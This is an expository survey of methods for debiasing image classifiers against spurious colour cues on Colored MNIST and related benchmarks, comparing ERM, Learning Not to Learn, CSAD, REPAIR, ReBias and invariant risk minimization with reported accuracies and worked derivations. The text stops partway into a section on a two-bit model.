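# Debiasing image classifiers on Colored MNIST and related spurious-correlation benchmarks

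## Spurious cues, Colored MNIST and how debiasing is measured

Colored MNIST is a family of image datasets made by adding colour to MNIST, a widely used collection of greyscale scans of the handwritten numerals 0 to 9. The colour is a spurious cue, meaning that it predicts a digit's label in the training data but not reliably in other data, such as the test set. For example, if almost every 3 in the training set is red and almost every 8 is green, a classifier can do very well in training by colour alone, but it will then mistake a green 3 for an 8. Shape is the core feature, the one the designer wants the classifier to use.

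Debiasing means changing the data, the training or the trained model so that predictions stop depending on a spurious cue. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) illustrate such a cue in *Invariant Risk Minimization* with a thought experiment about a network trained to tell cows from camels. Most cows in its training pictures stand in green pasture and most camels in desert, so the network learns to label green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", and then mislabels a cow at the beach. In photographs, nobody knows in advance how many spurious cues there are or how closely each one follows the label. On Colored MNIST, the experimenter plants the cue, controls its strength and knows which images break the pattern.

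### Why ordinary training settles on colour

The baseline for debiasing methods is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which is simply ordinary training. ERM looks for the classifier *f* that minimises the average loss over the training set,

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ is the i-th of n images, yᵢ is its label, and ℓ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Every image counts the same. If 99 percent of the training images have their digit's usual colour, a classifier that goes by colour alone gets 99 percent of them right, and learning shape can improve only the last 1 percent.

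This explains why ERM tolerates colour, but not why it prefers colour, since shape would fit the training images just as well. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018) drew the digits on a plane with shape along one axis and colour along the other. When each digit has its own colour, many boundaries divide the training images perfectly, whether by shape, colour or a mixture of both, and the data give no reason to choose one over another. They expected a network to use colour because colour is simple to extract.

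Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, tested that idea by training one network to name the digit and another to name the colour, both on a dataset in which 99 percent of the digits had their usual colour. They then measured both networks on images where digit and colour were unrelated. The digit classifier scored 50.34 percent, against 96.41 percent for the same kind of network trained on data without the correlation. The colour classifier scored 99.97 percent, against 100, so the correlation substantially harmed only digit recognition. They found the same asymmetry in Corrupted CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in which each class of object usually comes with its own kind of image corruption, such as frost. Accuracy on the object fell from 80.00 to 22.72 percent, while accuracy on the corruption fell only from 99.62 to 98.34 percent.

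Nam and colleagues conclude that a cue does damage only when it is easier to learn than the target. Their argument from the swap alone is slightly circular, because they infer ease of learning from the damage. Their loss curves give more independent support. When colour is the cue, the loss on images with the usual colour drops quickly towards zero. The loss on the exceptions first rises, as the network grows confident in colour, and starts to fall only once the loss on the usual images has nearly vanished.

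Spurious cues also affect the representation, the feature vector that a network computes from an image before its final classification layer. Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-N-Contrast*, trained a small convolutional network by ERM on digits with progressively stronger colour cues. As the cue grew stronger, the representation held more information about the colour and less about the digit, even though the network received only digit labels.

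### Spurious with respect to a task

The swap by Nam and colleagues also shows why nobody can tell from the pixels alone whether a cue is spurious. Both runs used the same images. The experimenters changed only what the classifier had to predict, so colour was the cue in one run and the target in the other. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. By this definition, whether a correlation is spurious depends on the conditions in which someone will use the classifier.

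Li and Vasconcelos (2019) similarly argue in *REPAIR* that a dataset is not defective just because it favours one kind of feature. If recognising a scene depends on recognising the objects in it, a scene dataset ought to reward object detection. Some cases are less clear. Kehrenberg, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Null-sampling for Interpretable and Fair Representations*, note that lipstick and gender are so closely correlated that a model forced to ignore gender may also ignore make-up. They think this is arguably the right outcome, but someone who wanted to detect make-up would disagree.

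A debiasing method therefore needs information beyond a single pool of labelled images. This information may be bias labels, which record the value of the cue for each image (here, its colour). It may be an assumption, such as that whatever the network learns first is the spurious cue. It can also come from having data in several environments, sets in which the cue is tied to the label with different strengths. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, cows stand on grass in 80 percent of the pictures from one country and 90 percent of those from another, and the difference shows that grass is an unreliable cue. Common practice tends to discard such information. MNIST's handwriting, for example, came from different writers under different conditions, but the makers of the dataset shuffled it so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers.

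### Groups and accuracies

An ordinary test set cannot reveal the problem, because it usually has the same bias as the training set. Li and Vasconcelos trained LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, on strongly coloured digits. It scored high on test digits coloured by the same scheme, but its accuracy on the original greyscale digits fell close to 10 percent, the rate expected from random guessing. They add that collecting more images by the same procedure only makes the problem worse.

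Researchers therefore count images that follow the pattern separately from those that break it. An image is bias-aligned if a rule based only on the cue would classify it correctly, and bias-conflicting otherwise. A group consists of all images with the same label and cue value, so two digits in two colours make four groups, and ten digits in ten colours make a hundred.

Here is an example with invented counts. A classifier has learned to rely mostly on colour, and the 10,000 test images have the same mix of colours as its training set.

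| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red 3 (bias-aligned) | 4,900 | 4,890 | 99.8% |
| Green 3 (bias-conflicting) | 100 | 2 | 2.0% |
| Green 8 (bias-aligned) | 4,900 | 4,895 | 99.9% |
| Red 8 (bias-conflicting) | 100 | 14 | 14.0% |
| All images | 10,000 | 9,801 | 98.0% |

Average accuracy is 98.0 percent. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, is 2.0 percent. Unbiased accuracy weights each group equally, which is equivalent to using a test set in which cue and label are unrelated. Here it is the mean of the four group accuracies, 53.9 percent. A second classifier that goes by shape and gets 90 percent right in every group scores 90 percent on all three measures. Choosing between the two on average accuracy would therefore favour the first, even though it cannot recognise a green 3.

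Zhang and colleagues define ERM as minimising the expected loss over the whole population, and worst-group loss as the highest expected loss in any group. Worst-group loss is a demanding measure but a noisy one, since it can depend on a small number of images. They ran group DRO, which uses bias labels to train hardest on whichever group has the highest loss, three times on their Colored MNIST. Its worst-group accuracy was 78.5 percent with a spread of 4.5 points, and its average accuracy was 90.6 percent with a spread of 0.1 points.

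A different problem with unbiased accuracy is that its floor depends on the number of classes. If a test set has *k* classes and gives each image one of *k* colours at random, one image in *k* will be bias-aligned by chance. A classifier that uses only colour then scores 50 percent with two classes, 20 percent with five and 10 percent with ten. In the five-class experiment of Zhang and colleagues, ERM scored almost exactly at this floor, with 20.1 percent average accuracy and 0.0 percent in the worst group. In the ten-class experiment of Nam and colleagues, the digit classifier's 50.34 percent combines about 100 percent on the aligned tenth of the images with 44.83 percent on the rest.

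With two classes, the bias-aligned images in an unbiased test set seriously inflate the accuracy of a classifier that relies on the bias. In one set of face photographs, half of the unbiased test images were bias-aligned, so *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports accuracy on the bias-conflicting images alone.

### The datasets that share the name

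Several research groups have built their own versions of Colored MNIST, which differ in the number of classes, where the colour goes, how the designer weakens the cue and what the test images look like. Li, Hoogs and Xu (2022) introduced the related Multi-Color MNIST in *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks*. Its background has two coloured halves, while the other datasets use a single colour.

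| Version | Classes and colours | What sets the strength of the cue | Test images | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Ten digits, each with a mean colour | Variance around the mean, from 0.02 (strongest) to 0.05 | Mean colour picked at random | Removing a known cue when the training set has no planted exceptions |
| Li and Vasconcelos | Ten digits, each with a mean colour | Variance around the mean | Digits with the same colour bias, and greyscale MNIST | How far a good score on similar images overstates digit recognition |
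| Kehrenberg and colleagues | As in Kim and colleagues, with the mean colours spread far apart | Standard deviation from 0.00 to 0.05 | Colours at random | Removing a cue that matches the label almost perfectly |
| Arjovsky and colleagues | Two classes with some wrong labels, two colours | A different tie between colour and label in each environment | An environment where the tie reverses | Using the change between environments to find the stable feature |
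| Nam and colleagues | Ten digits, ten randomly chosen colours with some noise | 95, 98, 99 or 99.5 percent bias-aligned images | Every digit-colour pair equally often | Learning from rare exceptions without bias labels |
| Lee and colleagues | Ten digits, ten colours on the digit itself | 0.5, 1, 2 or 5 percent bias-conflicting images | No strong link between colour and digit | Learning from exceptions that are few and alike |
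| Zhang and colleagues | Five classes of paired digits (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on), five colours | 99.5 percent of images in the class colour | Colours at random | Worst-group accuracy when a class has no single shape |
| Li and colleagues | Ten digits, with separate colours on the left and right background | 99 percent aligned on the left, 95 percent on the right | Aligned and conflicting images in balance for each side | Removing two cues of unequal strength |

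The versions of Colored MNIST differ most in whether they include bias-conflicting images, in which a digit clearly has the wrong colour. In the version by Kim and colleagues, every training image gets a colour near its digit's mean colour. Widening the variance makes the ten colours overlap, but no digit is deliberately given the wrong one. A method that looks for such digits has little to find there, so Kim and colleagues instead give their network the colour of each image and train it to ignore that information. Nam and colleagues explicitly assume that bias-conflicting images exist, and their dataset includes them. If their method scored poorly on the colours of Kim and colleagues, we would learn that its assumption fails there, but little about how well the method works where the assumption holds.

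The same colouring recipe can produce very different datasets. Kehrenberg and colleagues followed the recipe of Kim and colleagues but set the standard deviation of the colours at 0.05 or less, which gives a variance of at most 0.0025, one eighth of the smallest that Kim and colleagues had used. In this range, the method of Kim and colleagues did clearly worse than a plain network without debiasing at every setting except zero, where it did no better. In the original paper, the same method had come close to a network trained on greyscale images, for which colour is hardly a problem.

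Versions that specify a percentage of exceptions look easier to compare, using a measure from Li and Vasconcelos. They define a dataset's bias towards a feature as 1 − R/H(Y), where H(Y) is the entropy of the labels, or the uncertainty about the label before seeing any input, and R is the lowest loss a classifier can reach from that feature alone. The result is 0 if colour is uninformative and 1 if it fully determines the label. For ten equally common digits, with each colour treated as a distinct value and the exceptions spread evenly over the other nine colours, the bias is about 0.87 at 95 percent alignment and about 0.98 at 99.5 percent. Over this narrow range, the unbiased accuracy of ERM in the experiments of Nam and colleagues fell from 77.63 to 35.34 percent. The number of exceptions changes far more than the bias measure, falling from 3,000 of 60,000 training images to 300, or about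 three for each mismatched pair of digit and colour.

Lee and colleagues tested whether the problem was that those images were rare in training or that they were too alike. With a dataset containing 1 percent exceptions, they repeated the exceptions to fill half of every training batch and reached 67.19 percent. With a dataset containing 5 percent exceptions, they limited exceptions to 1 percent of each batch and reached 77.97 percent, so variety helped more than repetition. Hence 0.5 percent in one version may not be equivalent to 0.5 percent in another. Zhang and colleagues train on 80 percent of the usual MNIST training images and have only 20 mismatched pairs of class and colour, so each pair gets about a dozen images, compared with three in the ten-class version. But each of their classes covers two unlike shapes, which makes the core feature harder to learn.

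The closest thing to a fair comparison across versions is between the results of Nam and colleagues and those of Lee and colleagues. Both use ten digits, ten colours, the same percentages and a plain network with three hidden layers. Both report ERM and the method from *Learning from Failure* (LfF), which trains one network to be biased and a second to concentrate on the images the first gets wrong. Their unbiased accuracies, in percent, are below.

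| Bias-conflicting images | ERM, Nam and colleagues | ERM, Lee and colleagues | LfF, Nam and colleagues | LfF, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77.63 | 82.17 | 85.39 | 80.57 |
| 2% | 62.29 | 65.86 | 80.48 | 71.03 |
| 1% | 50.34 | 52.09 | 74.01 | 61.89 |
| 0.5% | 35.34 | 35.19 | 63.39 | 52.50 |

The ERM scores agree to within five points, and at 0.5 percent they are practically identical. The LfF scores differ by about five to twelve points. At 5 percent exceptions, Nam and colleagues report that LfF gains almost eight points over ERM, whereas Lee and colleagues report that it scored slightly lower than ERM, though by less than the spread between their runs. The choice of colours or the training settings may be responsible, but the published results are not enough to tell which. On the five paired classes of Zhang and colleagues, LfF reached 25.0 percent average accuracy,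 barely above the floor for a classifier that uses only colour, and 0.0 percent in the worst group.

The position of the colour also matters, because a tint on the digit shares its pixels with the shape, while a coloured background can in principle be cropped away. Multi-Color MNIST is also scored differently. Its unbiased accuracy is the mean accuracy over four cases: both background colours agree with the digit, only the left does, only the right does, or neither does. ERM scored 100.0, 97.1, 27.5 and 5.2 percent in these cases, for a mean of 57.4 percent. If the test set had instead drawn each side's colour evenly from ten, neither colour would agree with the digit in 81 percent of the images, and the same classifier would score about 16 percent. Biased MNIST has even more planted cues.

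Scores also depend on the tuning set, the held-out images used to choose hyperparameters and the final model. Zhang and colleagues coloured their tuning images at random, like the test set, and kept the model with the highest worst-group accuracy on those images. This requires bias labels for the tuning images and enough exceptions to fill every group. A researcher with only the tinted training digits has no bias labels and very few exceptions.

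## Removing colour from the representation when each image's colour is labelled

When colour is known to be the spurious cue and every training image's colour is labelled, the most direct remedy is to train a representation that contains no colour information. The final layer receives only this representation, so it cannot use colour to classify the image. *Learning Not to Learn*, by Kim and colleagues, takes this approach. However, because colour and digit are correlated in the training data, removing colour information can also remove information about the digit.

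### The colour predictor and the reversed gradient

The method uses three networks. The network *f* turns an image into a representation, *g* predicts the digit from that representation, and *h* predicts the colour from it. Ideally, training would minimise

E[ℓ(g(f(x)), y)] + λ I(C; f(X)).

The first term is the classification loss, as in ERM. In the second, C is the image's colour, λ is the weight on removing colour, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the representation reduces uncertainty about the colour. It equals H(C) − H(C | f(X)) and is zero when the representation and colour are independent.

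Nobody can compute this term directly, because it depends on the true probability of each colour given a representation. Kim and colleagues let *h* estimate that probability. Since H(C) is a fixed property of the data, lowering the mutual information amounts to raising H(C | f(X)), the uncertainty about colour that remains once the representation is known. The problem they actually train on is a contest between *h* and the other two networks:

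min over f, g and max over h of E[ℓ(g(f(x)), y)] − λ E[H(h(f(x)))] − μ E[ℓ(h(f(x)), c)],

where c is the colour label, H(h(f(x))) is the entropy of the colour probabilities that *h* gives out, and μ is a second weight. Training repeats these steps:

1. An image passes through *f*, and its representation goes to both *g* and *h*.
2. *h* adjusts its weights to predict the colour better.
3. The gradient of the colour loss continues back into *f*, but with its sign flipped. This is gradient reversal, a technique from domain adaptation. The signal that improves *h* at reading colour therefore changes *f* so that colour becomes harder to read.
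4. *f* and *g* adjust to predict the digit, and *f* also adjusts to push the output of *h* towards equal odds for every colour, with *h* held fixed.

The push towards equal odds matters because *h* can be wrong about colour while the representation still encodes it. If *h* confidently predicted green for every red digit, its loss would be high, but the representation would still separate red digits from the rest.

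Early in training, *f* and *g* classify digits by colour. Then *h* learns to predict the colour, and *f* starts to discard the colour information. By the end, *h* predicts colour poorly, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the missing colour information, not to a badly trained *h*.

Kim and colleagues computed this dataset's colour labels from the images, without manual annotation. They shrank each image by a factor of four, rounded its colour values to eight levels and used the result as the target for *h*.

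### Accuracy on digits, pets and faces

Kim and colleagues published their Colored MNIST results only as a graph. Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) report the accuracies as numbers in *Learning Bias-Invariant Representation by Cross-Sample Mutual Information Minimization*, where they compare them with those of their own method, CSAD. A smaller variance in colour means a stronger cue.

| Colour variance | ERM | Learning Not to Learn | CSAD |
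|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 47.6% | 81.8% | 94.3% |
| 0.025 | 54.2% | 88.2% | 96.1% |
| 0.030 | 66.4% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| 0.035 | 72.0% | 92.9% | 98.0% |
| 0.040 | 78.5% | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| 0.045 | 83.8% | 95.4% | 98.2% |
| 0.050 | 87.0% | 95.5% | 98.5% |

Learning Not to Learn gains 34 points over ERM at the strongest setting and 8.5 at the weakest. An earlier method by Alvi and colleagues, which pushes the colour predictor towards giving every colour equal probability but has no reversed gradient, reached 67.6 percent at the strongest setting. Kim and colleagues also recoloured the whole test set in a single digit's colour. ERM then tended to predict the same few digits regardless of shape, and it confused the colours of 1 and 3, which are similar blue-greens. The network trained with Learning Not to Learn did not show this pattern.

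CSAD is motivated by the objection that a single colour label can't express everything a red 0 has in common with other reddish digits. Zhu and colleagues split the representation into digit features and colour features. They then train an estimator to recognise when the digit features of one image and the colour features of another come from images of similar colour. If the estimator succeeds, the digit features still contain colour. Each round has four steps: update *f* and the digit branch on the digit loss, update the colour branch with *f* fixed, update the estimator, and update *f* alone to lower the estimated mutual information.

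CSAD keeps much of its lead even without comparing across images. With the split features and a standard estimator, accuracy at the strongest setting was already 89.6 percent. Adding cross-image pairs raised it to 93.3 percent, and comparing how images cluster in the two sets of features added one more point. Zhu and colleagues took the other methods' scores from earlier papers instead of rerunning the methods, so small gaps between columns mean little.

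Converting images to greyscale works about as well as Learning Not to Learn on digits, but it was less effective on photographs of pets. Kim and colleagues trained on bright dogs and dark cats, then tested on dark dogs and bright cats. ERM got 75.0 percent right, greyscale conversion 83.7, gradient reversal alone 83.6 and the full Learning Not to Learn method 90.3. Greyscale images still show brightness, which was the cue.

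Faces were harder to debias. Kim and colleagues trained a gender classifier on women under 30 and men of 40 or over, then tested it on the opposite combination. Removing age from the representation raised accuracy only from 59.9 to 68.0 percent, where chance is about 50, and CSAD later reached 70.4. Kim and colleagues presume that the gain is small because age and gender are not fully independent features of a face, so removing one also removes some of the other. The same can happen with digits and colours, where the loss is easy to calculate.

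### When colour and digit carry the same information

Suppose that ten digits are equally common and each always has its own colour. Naming the digit takes log₂(10), or 3.32 bits of information. The colour determines the digit and the digit determines the colour, so the two share all 3.32 bits. Anything the representation reveals about one it reveals equally about the other:

I(f(X); C) = I(f(X); Y).

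As the left side goes to zero, so does the right. A representation with no information about the colour of these images therefore has none about their digits, so *g* can predict the digits no better than chance.

The exact penalty cannot favour shape over colour here. A representation that records only shape contains 3.32 bits of information about colour, because the digit determines the colour, and one that records only colour contains the same amount.

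Yet the method still improved on ERM in the pet experiment, where every training dog was bright and every training cat dark. The penalty cannot have reached zero, or the classifier would have had nothing to learn from. A likely explanation is that *h* is a small network that can easily detect a colour the representation encodes directly, but needs more training to infer the colour from the animal's shape. The penalty would therefore fall more heavily on colour than on shape. This depends on the limits of *h* and the choice of λ, and the objective itself does not guarantee it. The advantage can be fragile, since the same method failed to beat a plain network in experiments by Kehrenberg and colleagues once the colours hardly varied within a digit.

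A few bias-conflicting images do not by themselves resolve the conflict. In general,

I(f(X); Y) ≤ I(f(X); C) + H(Y | C),

where H(Y | C) is the uncertainty about the digit that remains once the colour is known. If 95 percent of the images are bias-aligned and the exceptions spread evenly over the other colours, this remainder is only 0.44 bits. At 99 percent it is 0.11 bits. By Fano's inequality, which turns missing information into a minimum error rate, a classifier on a truly colour-free representation could then get at most about 40 percent and 24 percent of such images right.

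Bias-conflicting images make two solutions possible. One is to weight them more heavily until every colour is equally common within every digit. Colour then gives no information about the digit, H(Y | C) rises to the full 3.32 bits, and the network can discard colour without losing information about the digit.

The other is to penalise I(f(X); C | Y), the colour information that remains when the digit is already known. This penalty is positive if the representation distinguishes red 3s from green 3s, but not merely because most 3s are red. A representation of pure shape therefore incurs no penalty if the designer chose the colours without regard to the handwriting, and it keeps all its information about the digit. If each digit always appears in its own colour, however, the penalty is zero for every representation, including one that stores only colour. It can help only when the training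 data includes exceptions, such as green 3s.

### Reweighting the images or training against a colour-only network

Li and Vasconcelos's REPAIR reweights the images without changing the classification loss. It gives each image a weight between 0 and 1, chosen to minimise the bias score 1 − R/H(Y), with both R and H(Y) computed on the weighted data. A linear classifier first learns to predict the digit from the colour. REPAIR then raises the weights of the images that this classifier gets wrong, retrains it on the reweighted data and repeats. The final classifier trains on a resampled set, for example the half of the images with the highest weights. On strongly coloured digits, Li and Vasconcelos found that keeping the top half, or every image with a weight of at least 0.5, reduced the bias more than drawing images at random according to their weights.

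Nam and colleagues later ran REPAIR on their own coloured digits, where it beat ERM at all four levels of bias they tested, and by 21 points at the strongest. It may also have overcorrected. One in ten images in their unbiased test set is bias-aligned, so the accuracy on those images can be calculated from the two averages they report. At 99.5 percent alignment, REPAIR scored 56.4 percent overall and 57.3 percent on the bias-conflicting images, which implies about 49 percent on the aligned ones. Accuracy is six to ten points lower on the aligned images at all four levels. A network trained on too many bias-conflicting images could have learned to treat a digit's usual colour as evidence against that digit.

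ReBias, which Bahng and colleagues introduced in 2020, needs no colour labels for individual images. It relies on a second network whose design allows it to see the cue and little else. Chakraborty and Das (2021), in *RC2020 Report*, describe the version for digits and tried to reproduce its results. The main network has filters of 7 × 7 pixels. The colour-only network has the same four layers but filters of 1 × 1, so it examines one pixel at a time and cannot detect a stroke. Both learn to predict the digit. The main network also pays a penalty for statistical dependence between its output and that of the colour-only network:

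min over f of E[ℓ(f(x), y)] + λ max over g of HSIC(f, g).

Here *f* is the whole main network and *g* is the colour-only network. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures the dependence between two variables and, with suitable settings, is zero only when they are independent. The colour-only network in turn trains to predict the digit while raising HSIC, so it keeps detecting any colour that the main network uses.

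Chakraborty and Das matched the published digit results to within one percent and then added weaker cues. The table compares their unbiased accuracies with those of Nam and colleagues.

| Bias-aligned images | ERM, Nam and colleagues | REPAIR, Nam and colleagues | ERM, Chakraborty and Das | ReBias, Chakraborty and Das |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77.63% | 82.51% | 96.87% | 96.54% |
| 98% | 62.29% | 72.86% | 93.60% | 93.48% |
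| 99% | 50.34% | 67.28% | 88.05% | 87.61% |
| 99.5% | 35.34% | 56.40% | 73.04% | 75.79% |
| 99.7% | not tested | not tested | 48.55% | 61.99% |
| 99.9% | not tested | not tested | 10.17% | 21.11% |

ReBias helps substantially only when colour matches the digit in at least 99.7 percent of training images. At 99 percent and below, ordinary training does as well or slightly better. At 99.9 percent, a training set of 60,000 digits has about 60 exceptions, fewer than the 90 possible mismatched pairs of digit and colour. Chakraborty and Das suggest that a single planted colour may be too simple a test.

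The gap between the two ERM columns is larger than the gap between ERM and any debiasing method within one study. At 99.5 percent alignment, ERM scores 35 percent in one column and 73 percent in the other. Bahng and colleagues coloured the background and used a convolutional network, while Nam and colleagues used a network without convolutions. Either difference could contribute to the gap, and the results do not separate their effects.

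The limiting case also applies to ReBias. In the reproduction, the main network and the colour-only network both scored 100 percent on test digits with the same colour bias as the training set. Two networks that classify every digit correctly cannot be independent, so here too the penalty only shifts the balance between accuracy and independence.

Both methods have less support from tests on photographs. Li and Vasconcelos applied REPAIR to Kinetics, a set of video clips of human actions, to make the actions harder to identify from a single frame. Mean average precision on 12 actions in a different video collection rose from 61.5 to at most 63.5 percent. Chakraborty and Das could not reproduce the ReBias results on nine classes from the large ImageNet photograph collection because training became unstable after one pass through the data. They had to use batches of 16 images instead of the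 original 128, so their failure does not refute the published figures.

All four methods need someone to name the cue in advance. Learning Not to Learn and CSAD also need its value for each image, which is easy to compute for colour but not for age. Learning Not to Learn kept only 112,340 of 460,723 celebrity photographs after discarding those whose age or gender labels looked wrong. REPAIR needs features that capture the cue, and ReBias needs a network that can detect the cue but not the object. A network with one-pixel filters does this for colour, but no comparable design is obvious for age. A dataset with seven planted cues would need seven such labels or models.

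### Whether the removed cue can still be read

*h*'s poor performance at the end of training is weak evidence that the colour has been removed. *h* was trained while the representation kept changing to make it less accurate, and another network might do better. A stricter test is to freeze the finished representation and train a new classifier, called a probe, to predict colour from it.

Elazar and Goldberg found that such probes recover much of the information that adversarial training was supposed to suppress. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports the same for age-prediction models, where plain logistic regression recovered a considerable amount of the suppressed information. According to the paper, the adversary may be too weak, or the suppressed attribute may be correlated with the target. Such a correlation is a milder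 form of the limiting case, since a probe can recognise the digit and infer the colour from it. A fair test of a probe therefore has to use images where cue and label are unrelated, or images from a single class.

*Association Restoration Test* (2026) includes probes of the second kind. On three benchmarks with two classes each, it compares ERM with methods meant to unlearn a spurious cue. Models trained with some of these methods made fewer mistakes driven by the cue, but probes within a class still recovered the cue about as well as they did after ERM, which correlation with the label cannot explain. The paper cautions that the final layer may not use a cue that a probe can recover. A model's predictions can therefore improve while its representation keeps the cue, and training a new final layer on that representation may bring the problem back.

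One reason the information survives is that networks spread it across many of the numbers in an image's representation. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) examines a non-adversarial method that replaces the 100 most revealing of 512 such numbers. Linear probes for race, gender and age lost less than one percent of their accuracy. Methods that instead project out whole directions have other difficulties.

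Probe scores can also be misleading. In *Information-Theoretic Bias Assessment Of Learned Representations Of Pretrained Face Recognition*, Li and Abd-Almageed (2021) paired face representations with the wrong images, and a shallow probe for sex still scored 99.9 percent. A sound test on unseen images should not allow this, so a high probe score needs this control alongside it. They prefer to estimate the mutual information between the representation and the attribute, divided by the attribute's entropy, which fell almost to zero in the same check. For sex on the face collection CelebA, this measure was 0.954 after ordinary training and 0.929 after adversarial removal. Training a separate classifier for each sex lowered it to 0.829, the lowest of the four approaches they compared. The estimate is a lower bound, so the true values may be higher.

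Removing a cue can also remove information that has little to do with it. *BiasFlow* (2026) regularises a face network to rely less on gender, then probes it for other attributes. Several attributes correlated with gender became harder to predict, as the calculation for digits would suggest. But in some variants, probe accuracy also fell by up to 13.2 points for an open mouth and up to 9.9 points for black hair, though both are only weakly correlated with gender.

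## Invariant risk minimization on two differently coloured training sets

Learning Not to Learn and CSAD need the colour of each image. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, needs only the environment each image came from. Here, the environments are differently coloured training sets. IRM is designed to learn features that relate to the label in the same way in every environment, since a relationship that varies between training sets will probably vary again at test time.

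### Building the dataset

To test the method, Arjovsky and colleagues made a two-class version of Colored MNIST with two training environments and one test environment. The recipe for each image is as follows:

1. Give the digits 0 to 4 the preliminary label 0 and the digits 5 to 9 the preliminary label 1.
2. Flip this label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, which the classifier has to predict.
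3. Copy the final label to a colour code, then flip the code with probability 0.2 in the first training set, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test set.
4. Colour the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

A classifier that recognises every digit and ignores colour predicts the preliminary label, which matches the final label in 75 percent of images in every environment. Because the flips are random, no classifier that uses only shape can do better on new images. A classifier that predicts 1 for red and 0 for green is right whenever step 3 left the colour code unchanged.

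| Rule | First training set | Second training set | Training average | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour only | 80% | 90% | 85% | 10% |

Using both features doesn't improve training accuracy over colour alone. In the first training set, only shape is right in 15 percent of images (0.75 × 0.2) and only colour is right in 20 percent (0.25 × 0.8). The best policy is therefore to follow colour whenever the two disagree, which again gives 85 percent on average.

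Label noise in this dataset makes colour a better predictor of the training labels than shape, so ERM would rely on colour even if both features were equally easy to learn. In the ten-class versions, shape fits every training label, and ERM relies on colour because it is easier to learn.

### One classifier for every environment

Let Φ be the network that turns an image into a representation, w the classifier on top of it, and Rᵉ the average loss in environment e. IRM solves

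min over Φ and w of Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ), where w must be an optimal classifier on Φ in every training environment.

For the usual loss functions, this condition means that the average label of images with the same representation must be the same in every environment. A representation of colour fails, because about 80 percent of red images have label 1 in the first training set and about 90 percent in the second. A representation of shape passes, because 75 percent of the digits 5 to 9 have label 1 in both. Shuffling the two sets together hides the difference in how well colour predicts the label, because about 85 percent of red images in the combined set have label 1.

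Giving one training set more weight would not solve the problem. Arjovsky and colleagues show that minimising the loss in the worst training environment amounts to ERM with a different weight on each environment. Colour stays between 80 and 90 percent accurate whatever the weights, and shape stays at 75 percent. Making the representation's distribution within each label the same across environments could work here, much like the earlier penalty on colour information within a digit, but they point out that this would fail if the mix of digits also changed between environments.

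The exact IRM problem is hard to solve, because checking any Φ means finding the best classifier on it in each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the condition with a penalty:

min over Φ of Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (d/dw Rᵉ(w · Φ) at w = 1)² ].

Φ is now the whole network, which outputs a single number, and w is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. If multiplying all outputs by slightly more or less than 1 would lower the loss in some environment, the derivative of that loss with respect to w is not zero, and a penalty is added. The multiplier has to stay fixed because training could otherwise shrink Φ and enlarge w to compensate, bringing the penalty towards zero without changing any prediction.

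With logistic loss, the best output is the logarithm of the odds that the label is 1. For a red image and a network that uses only colour, this is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in the first training set and ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in the second. The output that minimises the average loss across both sets is ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73, which is too high for the first set and too low for the second. The derivatives used in the penalty are therefore about 0.087 for the first set and −0.087 for the second. A network that uses only shape should output ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 in both sets, so its penalty is zero.

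The penalty favours shape only if its weight λ is large enough. Summed over the two training sets, the loss is about 0.85 for the colour-only compromise and 1.12 for shape. The compromise's squared derivatives add up to only 0.015, so λ must exceed about 19 before shape has the lower total. In practice λ is much larger. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, describe the original training settings, in which λ stays at 1 for the first 50 to 250 steps and then jumps to a value between 100 and one million.

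### The original results and how they were tuned

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small fully connected networks ten times with each method. They also trained a greyscale model, which cannot use colour.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% ± 0.2 | 17.1% ± 0.6 |
| IRM | 70.8% ± 0.9 | 66.9% ± 2.5 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% ± 0.2 | 73.0% ± 0.4 |
| Best possible from shape | 75% | 75% |

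ERM's training accuracy is above 85 percent, the most that shape and colour together allow, so the network must have memorised some of the randomly flipped labels. Its test accuracy is above the 10 percent that a rule based only on colour would achieve, which suggests that shape had some influence. IRM's test accuracy is almost 50 points higher than ERM's and within about six points of the greyscale model's. However, IRM did not become fully invariant, because at extreme outputs the share of images with label 1 still differed between environments. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect that too few images had such outputs for the penalty to correct this.

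The comparison also favoured IRM because, according to Kamath and colleagues, the original experiment chose IRM's hyperparameters partly by accuracy on the test environment and set ERM's arbitrarily. They reran both methods 100 times with random hyperparameters, using squared loss, and IRMv1 still clearly beat ERM in test loss. But the network with the best IRMv1 objective on the training sets had a notably worse test loss than a model that outputs 0 for every image, so the objective did not identify the good networks that IRMv1 could find.

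### The two-bit model

To see what IRMv1 learns without optimisation problems or limited data, Kamath and colleagues reduce each image to two bits. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The shape bit X₁ equals Y except when it is flipped, which happens with probability α. The colour bit X₂ is defined the same way, with flip probability β. Only β changes between environments. The loss is half the squared difference between output and label, so a model that always outputs 0 has a loss of 0.5.

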